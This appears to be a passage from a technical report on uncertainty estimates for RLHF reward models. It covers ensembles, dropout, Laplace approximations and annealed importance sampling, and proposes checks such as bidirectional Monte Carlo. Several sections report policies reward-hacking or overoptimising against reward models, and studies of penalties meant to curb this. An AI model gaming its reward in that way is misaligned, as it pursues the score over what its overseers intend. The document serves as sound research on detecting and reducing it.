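| Gaussian fitted around a trained network (Laplace) | Mixed | Good loss, poor calibration |
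| Several networks pushed apart in their weights (two methods) | Small | Strong, often as good as ordinary training or better |
| Several networks pushed apart in their predictions (two methods) | Somewhat larger | Strong, often as good as ordinary training or better |

Cheng and colleagues recommend that practitioners choose the inference method first, then tune the temperature, before working on simple priors. They tuned the other training settings for accuracy on a limited budget and did not vary the scale of the priors.

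None of the seven methods samples the exact posterior, so the study cannot show which temperature an accurate AIS sample would need. It does suggest that a developer should not copy a temperature from a paper that used a different method. The weak effect of the prior may not carry over to AIS, since Cheng and colleagues cite earlier sampler-based work in which heavy-tailed priors did improve predictions. The study also includes no temperatures above 1, so it doesn't test the case for warm posteriors.

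### Tuning β on held-out preferences

A developer could score the samples at every β on held-out comparisons and report the posterior that predicts best. This takes little extra computation but would provide very little information about the width of the posterior. McLatchie and colleagues prove that once the posterior has concentrated, all values of β within a fixed positive range give nearly the same predictions, whether or not the model is correct.

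The annotator example shows how small the differences are. In one pair of responses, the estimated reward gap is 1 and the only uncertainty comes from one unit of detail.

| β | Posterior standard deviation of the gap | Coverage of the 90% interval | Predicted preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 18% | 0.7311 |
| 0.25 | 0.020 | 36% | 0.7310 |
| 0.02 | 0.071 | 90% | 0.7308 |
| 0.005 | 0.141 | 99.9% | 0.7302 |

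Lowering β from 1 to 0.02 corrects the coverage but changes the prediction by only about 0.0002. Reducing the standard error of the observed frequency to that size would take about 4 million independent held-out labels on such pairs.

With so little signal, the selected β can be erratic. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) simulated linear regressions with up to 5,000 observations and chose the β with the smallest error on a held-out 30% of the data. About half of the selected values were effectively infinite, which reduces the posterior to a single point, and the rest shrank towards zero as the dataset grew.

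When Ray and colleagues left an important variable out of the model and selected the power by Bayesian cross-validation, the power fell roughly as 1/n, so the posterior stopped narrowing. This was probably because the missing variable doubled the actual noise variance while the model's noise variance stayed fixed, so only a wide posterior over the weights could make the predictions less confident. Tuning β for a reward model could similarly make unmodelled label noise look like epistemic uncertainty.

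In *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, Wu and Martin (2021) tune the learning rate to calibrate predictions instead of parameters. McLatchie and colleagues explain that this approach also tempers the likelihood used to make each prediction. For Bradley-Terry, this tempering multiplies every reward gap by a constant, which can correct overconfident preference probabilities but cannot reverse a wrong ranking.

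The theorem on concentrated posteriors does not cover neural networks with uncertain inner layers, where temperature can change predictions a lot. For these networks, tuning β on held-out preferences could show which tempered posterior best predicts similar comparisons by similar annotators. If the same annotators label both the training and test data, their shared tastes will make a narrow posterior look better than it should. Testing on new annotators would remove that advantage, and testing on comparisons between the optimised policy's own responses would show whether the chosen β still works for those responses.

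## Uncertainty estimates now used for reward models

Developers usually estimate a reward model's uncertainty with ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, Laplace approximations, or models that predict a variance along with each reward. They rarely sample the reward model's posterior. The more common methods take much less computation than annealing, but they approximate different quantities.

### Ensembles

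Developers build an ensemble by training K reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Every member scores a response, and the standard deviation of the K scores is the uncertainty estimate. Training several full language models takes a lot of compute, so the members usually share one pretrained network and differ only in a small head or a low-rank adapter. *RewardUQ* tests an ensemble of 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units, and an ensemble of eight rank-16 adapters.

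How closely an ensemble's spread matches the posterior depends on what differs between its members. If a parameter has a Gaussian prior with variance 1 and the comparisons add precision Λ, its posterior variance is 1/(1 + Λ).

| What differs between members | Variance across members | Standard deviation, Λ = 10,000 | Standard deviation, Λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting point, with training run to the posterior's peak | 0 | 0 | 0 |
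| A penalty that pulls each member towards its own draw from the prior | 1/(1 + Λ)² | 0.0001 | 1 |
| The same penalty, plus a resampled dataset for each member | 1/(1 + Λ) | 0.01 | 1 |

If the model is correct, the last scheme reproduces the posterior. Penalising each head's distance from its random starting point, without resampling the data, gives the right spread where there are no data but far too little where data are plentiful. *RewardUQ*'s head ensemble uses this penalty without resampling, but the search over training settings turned the penalty off for two of the ten base models. Heads with hidden layers can also end in different minima, which adds some spread that this calculation leaves out.

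Heads on the same frozen network also share any gaps in its features. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters helped best-of-n sampling about as much as ensembles of full models, while ensembles of last layers helped only a little.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this when the reward model scores a response, and uses the variation between repeated scores to estimate uncertainty, so one network can be used instead of an ensemble.

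The usual justification is that the random masks define an approximate posterior over the weights, but the spread depends heavily on the dropout rate q. If a linear head scales up the surviving units to compensate for the missing ones, the variance of the reward is

q/(1 − q) × sum of (wᵢzᵢ)²,

where zᵢ is a feature and wᵢ is its weight. A reward made up of 100 contributions of size 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.23 at q = 0.05. The result is the same whether the weights came from 100 comparisons or 100,000, so q has to change with the amount of data for the spread to behave like a posterior's.

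*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) compared dropout with ensembles for choosing which comparisons to collect in simulated control tasks. The best results came from choosing the pairs on which ensemble members disagreed most about the winner.

### Laplace approximations

A Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the posterior's peak. For a linear head with reward θᵀz, where z is the frozen network's feature vector for a response, the precision matrix is

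H = sum over comparisons of p(1 − p)(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the chosen and rejected responses, p is the predicted preference probability, λ is the precision of the Gaussian prior and I is the identity matrix. The predictive standard deviation of one response's reward is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

The uncertainty of a reward gap is computed with z₁ − z₂ in place of z. Suppose the weight on one feature has a posterior standard deviation of 1, because that feature never varied within a comparison, and the weight on another has a standard deviation of 0.05. Two responses with features (1, 2) and (1, 1) each have a reward uncertainty of about 1, but the uncertainty of their gap is only 0.05. Someone who saw only the overlapping intervals for the two rewards could not tell that the gap is well known.

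*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* applies this approximation to a finished reward model without changing its training. The exact matrix for the model's 512-parameter head has about 262,000 entries. The matrix for a single adapter with 65,536 parameters would have 4.3 billion, so adapter methods also have to approximate the matrix.

Yang and colleagues apply the Laplace approximation to adapters and replace the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights. The variance of a reward is then gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights and Σ is their approximate posterior covariance. They note that using the linear approximation usually works better than sampling weights from the Gaussian. The earlier product model r = a·b·x suggests why, since moving from a = b = 1 to a = 1.5, b = 0.5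 leaves the valley of good settings and changes the true reward, but the linear approximation gives the same reward at both points. The method still describes only the neighbourhood of one trained solution.

### Models that predict a variance

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, train a network with two outputs for each response, a mean reward μ and a standard deviation s. The preference probability averages the logistic function over a Gaussian gap:

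P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = ∫ σ(t) Normal(t; μ₁ − μ₂, s₁² + s₂²) dt.

Training maximises the likelihood of the labels under this formula. A smaller variance raises the likelihood when the predicted means rank a pair correctly, and a larger variance raises it when they rank the pair wrongly. The variance therefore grows where labels conflict, even for a type of response that labellers have judged thousands of times. On an unfamiliar response, the variance can be wrong in the same way as the mean, since both are outputs of the network. Comparisons also constrain the variance weakly, since a gap of 1 with no variance and a gap of 1.6 with a combined standard deviation of 2 both give a preference probability of about 0.73.

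Sun and colleagues tested their model by reversing a growing share of the training labels. Its uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell, while the spread of a five-member ensemble did not follow this pattern. They count this against the ensemble, but it is reasonable for an epistemic measure. When half the labels are reversed at random, a large dataset will show that preferences are close to even, and the ensemble members should agree on this.

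Their model was also less certain about mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than about ordinary chat, while the ensemble was about equally certain about all of them. This is better evidence that the model is sensitive to unfamiliar data, but the test measured how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, which depends on the means as well as on s. Suppose every response has s = 1 and the means have a standard deviation of 2. A response with an average score then has an uncertainty of 0.71, and one that scores 4 points higher has an uncertainty of 0.26. Sun and colleagues subtract ten times this uncertainty from the reward during policy optimisation, which in this example would widen the high-scoring response's lead from 4 points to about 8.5.

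### RewardUQ's comparison

In February 2026, *RewardUQ* compared four of these methods using the same procedure: the head ensemble, the adapter ensemble, a Bayesian linear head with a Laplace approximation, and dropout. The dropout version uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on the comparisons and calculates the reward from how much training has raised a response's probability, so it has no separate reward head.

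The researchers trained on three datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They started from Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from versions with up to 8 billion that other developers had already trained as reward models on 26 million preference pairs. The adapter ensemble and dropout took more computation, so the researchers used them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. For the final test they used RewardBench, a set of comparisons covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. They also used a ranking score that rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones.

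No method was best in every setting. The choice of starting model and its size mattered most. The head ensemble and the linear head, which rely on frozen features, did much better when the starting model was already a reward model. When it was a general-purpose model, they did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout. The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings but trailed the head ensemble on the smallest dataset. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

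For the two models examined in detail, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, every method had an expected calibration error below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01. The methods performed similarly partly because, when choosing training settings, the researchers first discarded any with a calibration error above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01 on validation data. There were exceptions across the full set of models. For example, the head ensemble's bound error rose sharply at 32 billion parameters.

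The linear head's success is also weak evidence that its posterior is accurate. To save computation, *RewardUQ* leaves the factor p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, out of H. Where the data dominate the prior, the reported standard deviation is therefore at most half the Laplace value, and about a fifth of it for comparisons with a predicted gap of 3. The linear head's intervals extend only half a reported standard deviation on each side, compared with two for the head ensemble and dropout. Such an interval would contain at most about 20% of the Laplace posterior.

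The published formulas also use λ inconsistently. Training adds the penalty to the average loss, but H adds λ to a sum over comparisons. With λ = 0.01 and 62,000 comparisons, the training penalty corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.04 for the weights, while H corresponds to one of 10. If the code follows these formulas, the uncertainty in directions without data is about 250 times what the training penalty implies.

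To study the estimates separately from the complications of reinforcement learning, *RewardUQ* did not optimise any policies against its reward models. Its rankings may therefore not carry over to the responses of an optimised policy.

### Ensembles under optimisation

Early work by Thomas Coste and colleagues found that ensembles were effective at reducing overoptimisation when a larger reward model supplied the labels. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human labels instead and found several reward hacks that ensembles did not prevent, whether their members differed in pretraining or only in fine-tuning.

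*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) formally analyses policies optimised against an ensemble of K reward models. If the members' errors average out to zero, the policy's true reward approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√K. If the members share a bias, the policy converges to the one that is best for the biased average. The spread between members doesn't include the shared bias. For example, if each member's error combines a shared part with variance 1 and an individual part with variance 0.25, the average of five members has an error variance of 1.05, but the expected variance between their scores is only 0.25.

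Something similar happens when language models act as judges. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the combined judgements of several models improved at first on a set of school mathematics problems. With longer training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, as also happened with a single evaluator.

Developers also have to decide how to combine the members' scores. Hahami and colleagues derive three common rules from one formula:

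adjusted reward = −c · log(average of e^(−r/c)).

The formula gives the mean score when c is very large and the lowest score when c is close to zero. If the rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, it gives the earlier variance penalty. Suppose eight of ten ensemble members give a response 3 points and two give it −1. At c = 0.25, the formula gives −0.6, but the variance penalty gives −3.5, well below any member's score. Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly, with a relative error of about 71% for five members. Reducing that error to 10% would take about 200 members.

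### Penalties and Bayesian rewards in practice

Yang and colleagues tested their Laplace approximation in best-of-n sampling. They used a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold reward, trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on its preference labels, and sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. With an ordinary reward model, the gold reward eventually fell as n grew. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or variance from the predicted reward reduced this overoptimisation considerably, and the two penalties performed about equally well.

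They also combined the approximation with an ensemble of K members, calculating the variance of the average reward as the sum of the members' variances divided by K². This assumes that the members' errors are independent, although all the members were trained on the same prompts and labels, and it ignores differences between their means. If five members each have a variance of 1 and their means have a variance of 2, the formula gives 0.2, whereas treating the members as equally likely hypotheses about the reward gives 3.

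Sun and colleagues tested penalties in reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. A language model judged the policy's responses against GPT-4o's, and the policy won 14.6% of comparisons before training.

| Reward used in training | Steps before the win rate peaked | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
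| Ensemble mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Lowest score in the ensemble | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble mean minus a variance penalty | 896 | 47.8% |
| Predicted mean minus an overlap penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline but hardly improved the best result. The overlap penalty did best, but it can favour extreme scores, so its success does not show that it measures epistemic uncertainty. The table also has no error bars.

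Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 copies of GPT-2 with ordinary PPO and 80 with a version that multiplies the penalty for moving away from the original policy by the variance of ten reward models' scores. The share of policies that ended up worse than the original was 29% with ordinary PPO and 5% with the modified version, with no significant difference in mean reward. The variances were often well above 1, so the new penalty may also have been stronger on average. A comparison with a uniformly stronger penalty would show how much the variances contributed.

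*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* builds the reward from sparse, non-negative factors and trains an approximate posterior along with the network. A version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct optimised against this reward won 50% of comparisons with the original model and lost 22%, as judged by GPT-4.1. When two human experts judged 50 pairs, it won 51% and lost 31% on average. These comparisons show that the training helped, but not how much the Bayesian part contributed.

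The paper's benchmark results are weaker than its summary suggests, because the published averages for the untuned models do not match their individual scores. Recalculating the averages reduces the average gain across eight benchmarks from 12.2 points to 7.5 for this model, and from 6.6 to 0.2 for a second model. Most of the 7.5 points come from two benchmarks.

Other recent work adds new methods but less evidence about posterior accuracy. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers an approximate posterior from a few demonstrations when the model is used. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of intervals from errors on held-out data. It reports better calibration and less reward hacking on three preference datasets. The usual guarantee for conformal intervals requires new cases to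 resemble the held-out ones, so it may not hold once optimisation changes the responses.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents. The experiments used grid worlds and simulated robots with artificial annotators, so they are weak evidence about language reward models. Singha also assumes that errors in the reward are bounded by an increasing function of the measured uncertainty, but a shared bias breaks this relationship.

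### What an accurate posterior sample would add

These studies compare uncertainty estimates with held-out labels, a gold reward or the performance of a policy. These comparisons don't show whether a poor estimate is due to the approximation, the prior or the preference model. Izmailov and colleagues could separate these causes for image classifiers because they had long HMC runs as a reference. An accurate posterior sample would make this possible for reward models too, and a linear head is small enough that getting such a sample is feasible.

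Such a reference could expose large errors even in a model with one parameter. Suppose ten labellers all prefer the response with some feature, and the feature's weight has a prior standard deviation of 10. The Laplace approximation has a mean of 5.2 and gives a 10% probability that the weight is negative. The exact posterior is strongly skewed, with a mean of 9.8, and the probability of a negative weight is only about 0.002%.

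A posterior sample would also show how much weight each ensemble member should get. Ordinary ensembles weight every member by 1/K, although the members may represent regions with very different posterior mass. Weighting them by their likelihoods isn't AIS and generally gives the wrong answer, because the likelihood is a valid importance weight only for draws from the prior. Trained members have already been fitted to the data, and the density needed to correct for this is unknown. If they were exact posterior draws, their correct weights would be equal, and weighting them by likelihood would count every comparison twice. With a wide prior, that would make the posterior standard deviation too small by a factor of √2.

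Likelihood weighting also ignores volume. In Neal's two-mode example, the narrow peak is 128 times as high as the broad one but holds only twice the mass. One network at each peak, with equal prior densities, would get 99.2% and 0.8% of the weight instead of two thirds and one third. With realistic datasets, one member would usually get nearly all the weight, because a difference of 0.001 in average loss over 40,000 comparisons changes the likelihood by a factor of e⁴⁰. AIS avoids these problems because its runs start from a known distribution, and a region's volume affects how many runs reach it and their weights.

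The same annealing runs estimate the marginal likelihood, which ensembles and dropout do not provide. A Laplace approximation estimates it roughly from the height and curvature of one peak, and variational methods give a lower bound. For a linear head, the marginal likelihood could help set λ, which determines the uncertainty in directions that the comparisons never tested. Held-out comparisons of the same kind provide little information about those directions. The marginal likelihood can help only because all the weights share one λ, so the weights that the data determine can be used to infer a plausible scale for the rest.

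Marginal likelihoods could also compare a single shared reward with a model that gives each annotator a separate weight on detail, because both models assign a probability to the same labels. A much higher marginal likelihood for the second model would suggest that the shared reward's posterior is too narrow.

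## Annealing a linear reward head and checking the result

The easiest reward model to anneal is a linear head on a frozen language model, with a Gaussian prior on the weights and a Bradley-Terry likelihood. The design below is a proposal, because a limited search found no published work that used AIS or a tempered SMC sampler on a reward model's posterior.

The closest precedent uses ordinary Markov chain Monte Carlo. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, pretrained a network on demonstrations of Atari games, froze everything except the last layer, and sampled that layer's weights under a Bradley-Terry likelihood. Their method only had to add up stored features for each reward function it considered, whereas earlier Bayesian methods had to solve a planning problem, and it drew 100,000 samples in five minutes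 on a laptop. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) also samples a reward posterior with a Metropolis method, but uses simulated annealing only to choose the next question for the user.

### One mode at every temperature

Let xᵢ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one in comparison i, so that the reward gap is θᵀxᵢ. If each weight has prior variance τ², the negative log density of the tempered posterior is, up to a constant,

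|θ|²/(2τ²) + β · sum of log(1 + exp(−θᵀxᵢ)).

Its matrix of second derivatives is

I/τ² + β · sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ, where pᵢ = σ(θᵀxᵢ).

The curvature along any unit vector v is therefore 1/τ² plus β times the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(vᵀxᵢ)². No term in that sum is negative, so the curvature is at least 1/τ² everywhere. This makes every tempered posterior log-concave, with exactly one mode.

The proof depends on both the linear head and the Gaussian prior. It would fail with a Cauchy prior, because the log density of a Cauchy curves upwards in the tails. It would also fail if the inner layers were uncertain, because the reward would no longer be linear in the parameters.

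### The procedure

The program runs the language model once on each response and stores the feature differences in a matrix X with one row per comparison. It doesn't need the language model after that. For 40,000 comparisons and 512 features, X takes about 82 megabytes in single precision.

```
Inputs: X, prior standard deviation τ, schedule β_0 = 0 < ... < β_m = 1,
        number of runs N, Langevin steps per temperature s

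L(θ) = sum over rows x of X of log(1 + exp(−θ·x))
H    = second derivatives of L at the posterior's peak
Find the eigenvectors of H and their eigenvalues λ_j

For each run:
    draw θ from Normal(0, τ² I);  set logw = 0
    for k = 1 to m:
        logw = logw − (β_k − β_{k−1}) · L(θ)
        repeat s times:
            propose a Langevin step for temperature β_k, scaling it
                along eigenvector j by the variance 1/(1/τ² + β_k λ_j)
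            accept or reject it with the Metropolis-Hastings rule
    save θ and logw
```

The Langevin proposal drifts along the gradient, so a move and its reverse have different probabilities, and the acceptance rule must correct for the difference. The eigenvectors roughly describe the shape of every tempered posterior because the prior has the same variance in all directions. Errors in this shape slow the sampler but do not bias it. The developer should tune the step size on pilot runs and then keep it fixed.

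Le Fay and colleagues analyse a simpler move for Gaussian priors, which shrinks the current weights slightly and adds a scaled draw from the prior. If the largest prior variance is 1, the computation for tempering grows with √d times the sum of the prior variances, compared with d^(3/2) for a random walk. The two rates are equal when all weights have the same prior variance, so this move would help mainly when the prior confines most of the variation to a few directions. Their analysis assumes that the loss is lowest when all weights are zero, which is not true of a useful reward head.

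### Choosing the prior and the schedule

A prior standard deviation of τ = 1 per weight implies extreme reward gaps. If two responses differ by 1 in each of 512 features, their reward gap has a prior standard deviation of √512, or about 23. Labellers would then agree almost perfectly on most pairs. Setting τ to 0.09 reduces the standard deviation of the gap to about 2, which is more realistic.

This prior also shortens the path. Suppose the signs of the feature differences are uncorrelated. With gaps of this size, p(1 − p) averages about 0.15, so 40,000 comparisons add a precision of about 6,000 per weight to a prior precision of 128. The data precision is then Λ = 47 times the prior's, and the schedule is

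βₖ = (48^(k/m) − 1)/47.

The earlier Gaussian calculation, including the shift in the posterior's mean, gives about 5,600 temperatures for AIS and about 75 for SMC. With τ = 1 and the same data, AIS would need about 19,000.

Each gradient takes about 82 million operations. With 6,000 temperatures and five Langevin steps at each, 1,000 runs take about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations, or roughly four minutes on a GPU that sustains 10¹³ per second. Computing the features would take far longer, because running an 8-billion-parameter language model on 80,000 responses of 500 tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. A head with 4,096 features and the same prior on reward gaps would need about 14,000 temperatures and 20 times as much computation for annealing. The annealing estimates assume that five steps per temperature are enough, which only a test can confirm.

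Annealing is hardly necessary here if the developer only wants posterior averages. The posterior has one mode, and a single chain of 100,000 Langevin steps would take about 1/300 of the computation. AIS is worth the extra work if the developer also wants the marginal likelihood or the tempered posteriors, or wants to test the method on an easy case before trying a harder one.

### When a Laplace approximation is enough

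With many comparisons per weight and a fair amount of disagreement in the labels, AIS and a Laplace approximation should give nearly the same answer. (This check should use the full Laplace formula, since the version in *RewardUQ* leaves out the factor p(1 − p).) The two methods differ when labellers almost always agree. If one response has a feature that the other lacks in each of 1,000 comparisons, and the prior on the feature's weight is flat, the exact posterior has a simple formula.

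| Labels for the less popular response | Laplace mean | Exact mean | Laplace standard deviation | Exact standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 4.60 | 4.65 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 6.21 | 6.48 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 6.91 | 7.48 | 1.00 | 1.28 |

The accuracy of the approximation depends more on the number of dissenting labels than on the total number of labels. A dataset of 40,000 comparisons can still give a skewed posterior for a feature that nearly always decides the outcome.

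The difference is greatest when some setting of the weights fits every label. Even with coin-flip labels, this happens about half the time when there are twice as many comparisons as features, so 512 features are often enough to fit 1,000 comparisons perfectly. The likelihood then has no peak, because larger weights always fit better, and only the prior keeps the posterior finite.

Neither method includes uncertainty about the frozen features, so both miss any distinction that the network does not represent. If the network was already trained as a reward model on some of the same comparisons, the posterior counts those comparisons twice and can be too narrow.

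### Effective sample size and agreement between runs

A low effective sample size shows that the weights are too uneven, usually because the schedule is too short or the transitions are too slow. A high one is weaker evidence that the run worked, since the runs that missed the larger mode in Neal's two-mode test also had fairly even weights. A linear head rules out missing a mode, but a programming error can still produce a high effective sample size. For example, if the program never updated its weights, they would all be equal and the effective sample size would be perfect.

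Another check is to divide the runs into, say, ten groups and compare their estimates of the same reward gap. Disagreement reveals random error, but agreement is little evidence against errors that all the groups share, such as a wrong acceptance rule. Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, note two weaknesses of the corresponding check for ordinary Markov chains. All the chains may start in the same mode, and the statistics being compared may not be the ones that are wrong. Using a different algorithm isn't a complete safeguard either. In their earlier paper on the marginal likelihood, Grosse and colleagues pass on an observation that very different algorithms can give similar estimates, with little apparent uncertainty, that are far from the truth.

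### Bidirectional Monte Carlo

A stronger check uses simulated labels. The developer draws a reward function θ* from the prior and uses the Bradley-Terry model to simulate a label for each real pair of responses. As with the simulated labellers discussed earlier, θ* is then an exact draw from the posterior given those labels, obtained without running a sampler.

Bidirectional Monte Carlo, which Grosse and colleagues introduced in the earlier paper, anneals in both directions on this dataset. The forward runs go from the prior to the posterior as usual. The reverse runs start at θ* and go back to the prior, using the same temperatures in reverse order and moving before each weight update instead of after.

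The bounds follow from the earlier proof that AIS weights are valid. A forward trajectory has density F, the reverse process has unnormalised density B with total mass p(D), and the weight is w = B/F. The average of w over forward trajectories is p(D). Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log w is at most log p(D), which is the lower bound mentioned earlier. By Markov's inequality, the probability that log w exceeds log p(D) by more than b is at most e^(−b).

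Reverse trajectories have density B/p(D). Over these, the average of 1/w is

∫ (B/p(D)) · (F/B) = 1/p(D).

Applying the same two arguments to 1/w reverses the inequalities. The average of log w over reverse trajectories is at least log p(D), and the chance that log w falls more than b below log p(D) is at most e^(−b). Reverse runs therefore give an upper bound. If the developer extends both bounds outwards by 5 nats, the interval excludes the true value at most 1.3% of the time.

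With several reverse runs, the program averages 1/w and takes the negative logarithm of the result. Without intermediate temperatures, this reduces to the harmonic mean of the likelihood, a well-known but very unreliable estimator.

### What the gap measures

The gap between the two bounds also limits the error in the posterior samples. The forward average of log w is expected to be below log p(D) by the KL divergence from the forward trajectories to the reverse ones, and the reverse average is expected to be above it by the divergence in the other direction. The expected gap is the sum of these two divergences, called the Jeffreys divergence. Looking only at the endpoints cannot increase a divergence, so the expected gap is at least as large as the Jeffreys divergence between the runs' unweighted endpoints and the true posterior.

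If the log weights are roughly Gaussian with variance s, the expected gap between single runs is s. The schedule above is designed to give a variance of 1, so the gap should be about 1 nat, and a much larger one would mean that the transitions are too slow. A gap of 1 nat is small for a marginal likelihood but not for an interval, because the endpoints of the runs could still be off by a whole posterior standard deviation in one direction. A 90% interval computed from the unweighted endpoints would then contain the true value only 74% of the time. Weighting the endpoints corrects for such a shift, but the gap does not measure how well.

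Grosse, Ancha and Roy tested how tight the bound is on a 7 × 7 grid, where they could compute the true divergence. With 1,000 temperatures, the results were:

| Target distribution | True divergence | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle random landscape | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| Rugged random landscape | 1.84 | 2.31 |
| Four regions separated by a barrier | 1.09 | 1.18 |

The gap was loose where the sampler did well and fairly tight where it did badly, so it is a useful warning sign.

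It can also expose bugs, because in correct code the reverse estimate should almost never be much lower than the forward one. When the researchers found a much lower reverse estimate in WebPPL, a programming language for probabilistic models, they traced it to an error in how the software sampled from a multivariate Gaussian.

### The original experiments

Grosse and colleagues used the method to compare estimators of the marginal likelihood. They simulated datasets of 50 points in 25 dimensions from a clustering model, a low-rank matrix model and a model with binary attributes. With the longest schedules, forward and reverse AIS agreed to within 1 nat on all three, which gave a reliable estimate of the true value. The table shows how long each of the best methods took to get its root-mean-square error below 10 nats, with the error it reached in brackets.

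| Method | Clustering | Low-rank | Binary attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | 38 seconds (7.0) | 1.6 seconds (8.6) | 16.5 minutes (7.5) |
| SMC with one particle | 9.7 seconds (4.6) | Not reached | 69 minutes (4.7) |
| Nested sampling | 51 seconds (5.7) | Not reached | 15.1 minutes (9.0) |

They recommend trying AIS first. The harmonic mean estimator and importance sampling from the prior were far from the true value on the clustering data, and running them longer barely helped. Averaging 25 runs of an inaccurate method also made little difference, which is another reason not to rely on agreement between runs.

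These models have hidden variables that a linear head lacks, so their running times do not carry over. The researchers fixed settings such as the noise variance because drawing them from broad priors usually produced datasets whose structure was either undetectable or obvious. The same concern applies to a reward head with τ = 1, whose simulated labels would have almost no noise and so would make the structure obvious.

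For real data, Grosse, Ancha and Roy suggest estimating such settings from the real dataset, using them to simulate new data, and running AIS in both directions on the simulated data. The developer then runs forward AIS on the real data with increasingly long schedules and checks that the estimates level off at about the same rate as on the simulated data. In a test with linear regression, the rates were about the same. The researchers call this comparison a heuristic and say they would prefer a stronger one.

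### Simulation-based calibration

Bidirectional Monte Carlo gives a single number for the whole posterior. Simulation-based calibration tests the reward gaps themselves, using many simulated datasets:

1. Draw a true reward function from the prior and simulate the labels.
2. Run AIS on those labels and draw 19 samples from the results, with probabilities proportional to their weights.
3. Compute the reward gap of a chosen pair of responses for each sample, and count how many are below the true gap.
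4. Repeat with new reward functions, and plot how often each count from 0 to 19 occurs.

If the sampler is correct, the true gap is one more draw from the same posterior, so all 20 counts are equally likely. Too many counts near 0 and 19 mean the posterior is too narrow, too many in the middle mean it is too wide, and a slope means it is biased. The samples have to be nearly independent, because if a few runs hold most of the weight, the 19 samples will include many copies and the extreme counts will be too common.

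With 200 datasets, a correct sampler should produce a count of 0 or 19 about 20 times, give or take 4. If the posterior were half as wide as it should be, this would happen about 75 times. If it were only 5% too narrow, this would happen about 23 times, which is hard to tell from chance. At four minutes per dataset, the test would take about 14 hours.

The developer should rank the log likelihood as well to catch a sampler that just returns the prior, because the true reward function fits its own labels much better than a typical draw from the prior does. The test should also include pairs that trade one feature against another, since errors in the correlations between weights may not show up on ordinary pairs.

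### Simulated annotators who break the model

These tests check the sampler but not the preference model, because the simulated labels come from that model. Experiments on reward learning can have the same limitation. For example, *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) simulates annotators who choose with probabilities proportional to the exponential of a scaled reward, and sets the scale so that about 95% of their answers agree with the true reward.

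A further test would keep the sampler and make the annotator's mistakes more realistic. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) notes that human raters make mistakes at a constant rate, even when one option is much better, whereas in the Bradley-Terry model mistakes disappear as the gap grows.

Suppose simulated annotators answer at random 10% of the time and otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry model. The reward has one feature with a true weight of 1, and the two responses differ in that feature by 1 in half of the 40,000 comparisons and by 5 in the rest. When the difference is 5, the annotators choose the better response 94.4% of the time, compared with 99.3% if they never answered at random. The best-fitting weight under the Bradley-Terry model falls to about 0.61, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.006. The true weight is more than 60 standard deviations from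 this estimate, even though the sampler is working perfectly.

In this example the ranking of the responses is still right, but other changes could reverse it, such as giving the annotators different weights or making their preferences depend on a feature that the head lacks. The test should also change the mix of responses between fitting and evaluation, to measure the dependence on this mix that *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves.

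Bidirectional Monte Carlo no longer applies when the annotator doesn't follow the preference model, because the true reward is then not a draw from the posterior. The developer should first check the sampler on labels from an annotator who follows the model, then switch to one who doesn't and measure how often the 90% intervals contain the true gap. If coverage drops, the mismatch between annotator and model is responsible. Running a Laplace approximation and an ensemble on the same labels would show whether more accurate sampling still improves coverage when the preference model is wrong.
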